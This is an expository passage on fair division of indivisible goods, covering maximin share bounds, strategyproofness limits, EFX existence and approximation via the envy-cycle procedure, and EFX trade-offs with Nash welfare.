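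A rule that uses only the rankings must work for all these possibilities at once. A factor of alpha therefore requires about alpha × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) of all the goods, so alpha can't exceed 12/25, or 48%. With n people, the limit is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is about 19% for a hundred people and 13% for a thousand. As n grows, the best factor for rankings is of order 1/log n, while the factor for numerical values tends to 1. Using only rankings does less harm for chores, where a factor of 5/3 is possible for any number of people.

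Comparing whole bundles gives far more information than ranking single goods. Lin and colleagues prove that an algorithm that only asks people which of two bundles they prefer can give everyone nearly a full share in a large group. The algorithm keeps a guess at each person's values and looks at bundles worth about a share under that guess. It uses comparisons to find the person's favourite and least favourite of these bundles. If the least favourite is worth clearly less than a share, the guess is wrong, so the algorithm raises its guess for goods only in the favourite and lowers it for goods only in the least favourite. This brings the guess closer to the person's true values.

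The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of goods, but with the eighth power of the number of people. With a hundred people and a permitted loss of 10%, the formula gives about 10^22 questions before any constants. The result shows that numerical values aren't necessary in principle, but no group could answer that many questions. For any number of people, earlier comparison-based methods guarantee half a share for goods and close to 13/11 of a share for chores.

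### What honesty costs

People may also misreport their values. Suppose a computer runs divide-and-choose on reported values, dividing for Ann and choosing for Bob. Ann values three goods at 5, 3 and 2, and Bob values them at 1, 6 and 3. If Ann is honest, the computer puts the first good in one bundle and the other two in the second. Bob gets the second bundle, and Ann gets the first, worth 5 to her. If she reports 3, 5 and 2 instead, the computer puts the second good by itself. Bob gets that good, and Ann gets the other two, worth 7 to her.

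Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, study rules under which nobody can gain by lying. If a rule uses a lottery, lying must not increase anyone's expected value, and the fairness guarantee must hold for every possible draw. For two people, the best possible guarantee under such a rule is 2/3 of each person's maximin share, although full shares are always possible without the requirement that nobody gain by lying. For three people, the guarantee is at most 6/7, and for four or more at most 9/10. The best known rule of this kind for any number of people, by Ma, Tao and Wang, guarantees 1/6.

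The limit of 9/10 comes from instances with only five more goods than people, where full shares always exist, so the whole loss is due to requiring that no one can gain by lying. Unlike the loss from indivisible goods, this loss doesn't vanish in large groups. The limit holds even if everyone has the same publicly known ranking of the goods and can lie only about how much more they value one good than another.

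Tolerating very small gains from lying doesn't help much either. To guarantee 95% of a share to a hundred people, a rule must let somebody gain at least about 0.05% by lying, and Babaioff and Frosh don't show that a gain this small would be enough. If a rule for two people uses no lottery and must hand out every good, its best factor falls towards zero as the number of goods grows.

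## Envy-freeness up to any good: a trade-off curve with welfare

A maximin share depends only on how one person would divide the goods, not on what the others receive. An heir can therefore get her full maximin share and still prefer her brother's bundle. Envy-freeness rules this out by requiring that everyone value their own bundle at least as much as anyone else's.

### Three goods, two people

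Suppose Ann and Bob divide three goods, and both value *a* and *b* at 1 each and *c* at 3. The total is 5, so one of them always gets less and no division is envy-free. Two weaker axioms require only that the envy disappear when one good is removed from the other person's bundle.

Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which Budish proposed, requires that the envy end when some single good is removed from the envied bundle. If Ann gets *a* and Bob gets *b* and *c*, she has 1 and he has 4. Without *c*, his bundle would be worth only 1, so the division is EF1 even though Bob has four times as much.

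Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) requires that the envy end whichever good is removed from the envied bundle. The same division fails, because removing *b* leaves Bob with *c*, which is worth 3 to Ann. Giving Ann *a* and *b* and Bob only *c* satisfies EFX. Ann values her bundle at 2 and his at 3, so she envies him, but removing his only good would end the envy.

Ioannis Caragiannis, who helped propose EFX in 2016, called it the property "closest to fairness", according to Quanta Magazine. The original definition covered the removal of only those goods that the envious person values. In many later papers, the definition also covers goods that person finds worthless. This is stricter, because Ann's envy of Bob must then end even if he loses something she doesn't want.

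A division is alpha-EFX if everyone values their own bundle at least alpha times as much as any other bundle with any one good removed. In the division that fails EFX, Ann values her own bundle at 1 and another bundle, with one good removed, at 3, so alpha is 1/3.

### Exact EFX in late 2026

Whether an exact EFX division always exists depends on how people value bundles. Nobody knows whether one always exists when values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. *Existence of EFX Allocations*, a page in Epoch AI's collection of open problems, asks for a counterexample and treats the known failure of EFX for chores as some evidence that one exists. A counterexample would need at least four people, because Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved that three people with additive values always have an EFX division. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General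 Valuation* (2026) lists other solved cases: groups with at most three different sets of values, goods that each have one of two values, and four people with at most nine goods.

For more general values, an EFX allocation need not exist. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight goods: two each of types A, B and C, and single goods x and y. Ann's own type is A, Ben's is B and Cal's is C. Each person values a bundle by its best pair of goods. A good of their own type with y is worth 6, one good of each of the other two types is worth 5, a good of their own type with x is worth 4, and any other pair is worth at most 3.

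These values allow only one EFX division, apart from versions that swap the roles of the three people. Ann gets A and y, Ben gets B, C, C and x, and Cal gets A and B. Akrami and colleagues then add a rule that a bundle containing x and both of the other two types is worth 7. Ann values her own bundle at 6, but if Ben loses one C, she values his remaining B, C and x at 7, so the division is no longer EFX.

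The new rule doesn't make any other division EFX. There is only one x, so only one person can have such a triple. If Ann has it, Ben needs A and C, and Cal needs A and B. Only y is left, and whoever gets it then holds a pair worth 6 to Ben or Cal, who has only 5.

Akrami and colleagues first found a counterexample with a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, and then looked for a symmetric one that people could check by hand. They also turned it into an example with submodular values, under which a good adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. With three people, eight is the smallest number of goods for which an EFX division can fail to exist.

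| How people value bundles | Factor that is always possible | Upper limit on the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.648 | none known below 1 |
| Submodular | 1/2 | 0.957 |
| Subadditive (two bundles together are worth at most the sum of both) | 1/2 | 0.891 |
| Any values that never fall when a good is added | none | 0 |

The factor of 0.648 for additive values dates from November 2026. Vishwa Prakash HV developed the proof in *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and verified the existence theorem in Lean. The result holds for any number of people, under the stricter definition in which the removed good may be worthless.

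Plaut and Roughgarden proved a factor of 1/2 in 2018, and *Multiple Birds with One Stone* (Amanatidis, Markakis and Ntokos, 2019) raised it to 0.618. For seven years, researchers improved on 0.618 only in special cases. They reached 2/3 for up to seven people in 2024 and for groups with at most four different sets of values in 2026. *Approximate Envy-Free Allocations up to any k Goods* (2026) extended the 2/3 result to up to eight people and proved a factor of 3/4 for any number of people if the envious person may remove any two goods.

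An alpha-EFX division also guarantees everyone a fraction of their maximin share, but the guarantee is weak. According to *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS* (2026), everyone gets at least 10/17 × alpha of their share, or about 38% when alpha is 0.648.

### The envy-cycle procedure

Most of these factors come from a procedure that Lipton and colleagues published in 2004. It hands out goods one at a time, always to someone whose bundle nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some people must form a cycle in which each envies the next, and each of them takes the next person's bundle. The bundles stay the same and everyone in the cycle gains, so these swaps must eventually end with someone whom nobody envies.

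The result is always EF1. Nobody envied a bundle just before it received its last good, and nobody's own bundle has lost value since, so removing that good eliminates any envy of the bundle.

EFX can fail badly, however, because the last good added stays in the bundle when a different one is removed. Suppose two people both value three goods at 1, 1 and 100, and the procedure hands them out in that order. Each person gets one of the small goods, then one of them also gets the large good. Removing the small good still leaves that person with a bundle worth 100, while the other person's is worth 1.

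The problem is that the last good is so large compared with what the other person has. Suppose instead that everyone starts with a bundle, and that nobody values any unassigned good at more than γ times their own bundle. When the procedure adds a good to a bundle that nobody envies, each other person values the original bundle at no more than their own and the new good at no more than γ times their own, so they value the larger bundle at no more than 1 + γ times their own. If the starting bundles are alpha-EFX, the final division has a factor of at least the smaller of alpha and 1/(1 + γ).

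This already gives the factor of 1/2. Suppose each person in turn picks their favourite remaining good. The resulting allocation is exactly EFX, because each bundle holds one good and removing it leaves nothing. Nobody prefers a leftover good to their own pick, so γ is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 + 1).

### Why the golden ratio appears

Getting a better factor requires starting bundles that are worth more relative to the leftover goods. If everyone picked two goods, no leftover would be worth more than half of a person's bundle, and 1/(1 + γ) would be 2/3. But a bundle of two goods can violate EFX if one of them is very valuable to somebody else.

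Amanatidis and colleagues therefore give some people only one good to start with. People again pick in turn, but anyone who values an earlier pick at more than t times the best good still available takes that pick, and its previous owner picks again. Nobody can take a good that has already been taken this way. People who took someone else's pick start with only that good, and everyone else picks a second one.

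The choice of t affects both parts of the factor.

- Someone with two goods may value another person's first pick at up to t times their own. If the other person's second good is removed, the comparison is with that first pick, so the starting bundles have a factor of at least 1/t.
- Someone who took a good values it at more than t times any leftover good, so γ is 1/t for them. For people with two goods, γ is at most 1/2. If t is at most 2, handing out the rest therefore gives a factor of at least 1/(1 + 1/t).

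These two factors are 0.667 and 0.6 when t = 1.5, and 0.5 and 0.667 when t = 2. The smaller one counts, so the best t makes them equal. This happens when t = 1 + 1/t, so t is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and both factors are 1/t, about 0.618.

Reaching 0.648 requires leftover goods to be worth at most 0.544 times a person's bundle. The obstacle is goods that are too valuable to others to share a bundle with a second good, but not valuable enough to their owner to make up for the leftovers. HV puts some of these goods in bundles of three, where the other two goods are enough for the owner. The algorithm can later take the valuable good out and use it to compensate someone else.

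After this step, each person still finds at most one leftover good too valuable. The ordinary envy-cycle procedure can't handle these exceptions because it never takes goods back. HV's version may temporarily give people worse bundles and return goods to the pool, and a separate measure of progress guarantees that it ends.

### What EFX costs in Nash welfare

The Nash product rule for budgets has a counterpart for goods, which maximises the product of people's values. Nash welfare is the nth root of that product for n people, so doubling everyone's value doubles it. *On Optimal Tradeoffs between EFX and Nash Welfare* (Feldman, Mauras and Ponitka, 2023) shows that, for additive values, some alpha-EFX division always achieves at least 1/(1 + alpha) of the maximum Nash welfare, and that no larger fraction can be guaranteed.

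The instance that limits this fraction has ten heirs dividing nine paintings and ten keepsakes. Each heir values a different keepsake at 1 and the others at 0. In the version for exact EFX, each painting is worth slightly more than 1 to everyone. The allocation that maximises Nash welfare gives nine heirs a painting and their own keepsake, worth about 2 together, and gives the tenth only their own keepsake, worth 1. Its Nash welfare is 2^0.9, or about 1.87.

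In any division, some heir gets no painting and has a value of at most 1. If another heir has a painting and anything else, removing the other item leaves a painting, which the heir without one values at slightly more than 1. So under EFX, an heir with a painting can have nothing else. Every heir's value is then at most about 1, and the Nash welfare is at most 54% of the maximum. With more heirs, the one without a painting has less effect on the Nash welfare, and the fraction approaches 1/2.

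For other values of alpha, each painting is worth slightly more than 1/alpha. With alpha = 1/2, for example, the value nine heirs receive drops from 3 to 2 when they lose their keepsakes, so they keep two thirds of it.

| Factor for EFX | Guaranteed fraction of the maximum Nash welfare | Limit with ten heirs | Guarantee covers handing out all goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80% | 82% | yes |
| 1/2 | 67% | 69% | yes |
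| 0.618 | 62% | 65% | yes |
| 1 | 50% | 54% | no |

### Trimming the best division

To prove the guarantee, Feldman and colleagues start from the division with the highest Nash welfare and trim its bundles. People claim bundles one at a time. They claim their original bundle if it is intact and satisfies alpha-EFX compared with the others, or if it has lost goods and what is left satisfies exact EFX. Otherwise they find the bundle that would be worth most to them with one good removed, remove that good and claim the rest. Anyone who had already claimed that bundle has to claim again.

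Suppose alpha is 1, and Ann and Bob have one painting, worth 1.1 to each of them, and a keepsake each. Ann starts with the painting and her keepsake, and Bob has his own keepsake, worth 1 to him. Bob would still envy Ann if she lost her keepsake, so he removes it from her bundle and claims the painting. Ann now has no bundle, so she reclaims the painting, the only good left in her original bundle. Bob no longer envies her in the EFX sense and claims his own keepsake. Ann's keepsake is left over.

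No bundle ever loses too much, because otherwise the original division would not have had the highest Nash welfare. Suppose Bob's own bundle is intact and he claims what is left of Ann's, which he does only if it is worth more to him than 1/alpha times his own bundle. If this remainder were worth less than 1/(1 + alpha) of Ann's original bundle to her, the removed goods would be worth more than alpha/(1 + alpha) of that bundle to her.

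We could give Ann the removed goods and give Bob both his own bundle and the remainder. Ann would then have more than alpha/(1 + alpha) times her original value, and Bob would have more than (1 + alpha)/alpha times his. These factors multiply to 1, so the product of their values would rise, which is impossible. If other people's claims link Ann and Bob, each of those people also gains from the exchange, and the same argument works. Everyone ends up with a bundle they value at least as much as what is left of their own, so everyone keeps at least 1/(1 + alpha) of their original value.

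### Handing out the leftovers

A similar exchange limits the value of the leftover goods. Suppose Bob's bundle is intact and he values the goods removed from Ann's bundle at more than alpha times his own. If he received them, his value would rise by a factor of more than 1 + alpha and Ann's would fall by a factor of at most 1 + alpha, so the product would again rise. Feldman and colleagues extend this argument to people whose bundles have lost goods.

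So γ is at most alpha, and the envy-cycle procedure can hand out the leftover goods with a factor of alpha or 1/(1 + alpha), whichever is smaller. This factor equals alpha as long as alpha is at most 0.618. Trimming for exact EFX and then handing out everything lowers the guarantee to 1/2, so it is better to aim for 0.618 from the start. HV's factor of 0.648 also covers all goods, but it has no welfare guarantee.

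Finding the division with the highest Nash welfare is NP-hard. Trimming can also start from a division that approximates the maximum, and polynomial-time algorithms reach about 69% of the maximum for additive values. With alpha = 1/2, trimming then guarantees about 46% of the maximum Nash welfare, compared with 67% when it starts from the exact maximum.

For subadditive values, the same trade-off holds for alpha up to 1/2, with all goods allocated. For arbitrary values that never fall when a good is added, it is impossible to guarantee both a positive EFX factor and a positive fraction of the maximum Nash welfare.

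Other measures of efficiency are less compatible with EFX. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bei and colleagues that an exact EFX division can't guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/√n of the highest total value. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) proves that for any alpha above 2/3, there is a case with four people and nine goods where no alpha-EFX division is Pareto efficient.

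EF1, by contrast, requires no loss of Nash welfare, because for additive values the division with the highest Nash welfare is always EF1. In the example with the paintings, the tenth heir's envy would end if the painting were removed from the other heir's share. EFX makes nine heirs give up keepsakes that nobody else wants, without benefiting the tenth. An executor could reasonably prefer the division with the highest Nash welfare here. Maximizing Nash welfare also avoids the worst EF1 division of Ann and Bob's three goods, because 2 × 3 is more than 1 × 4.
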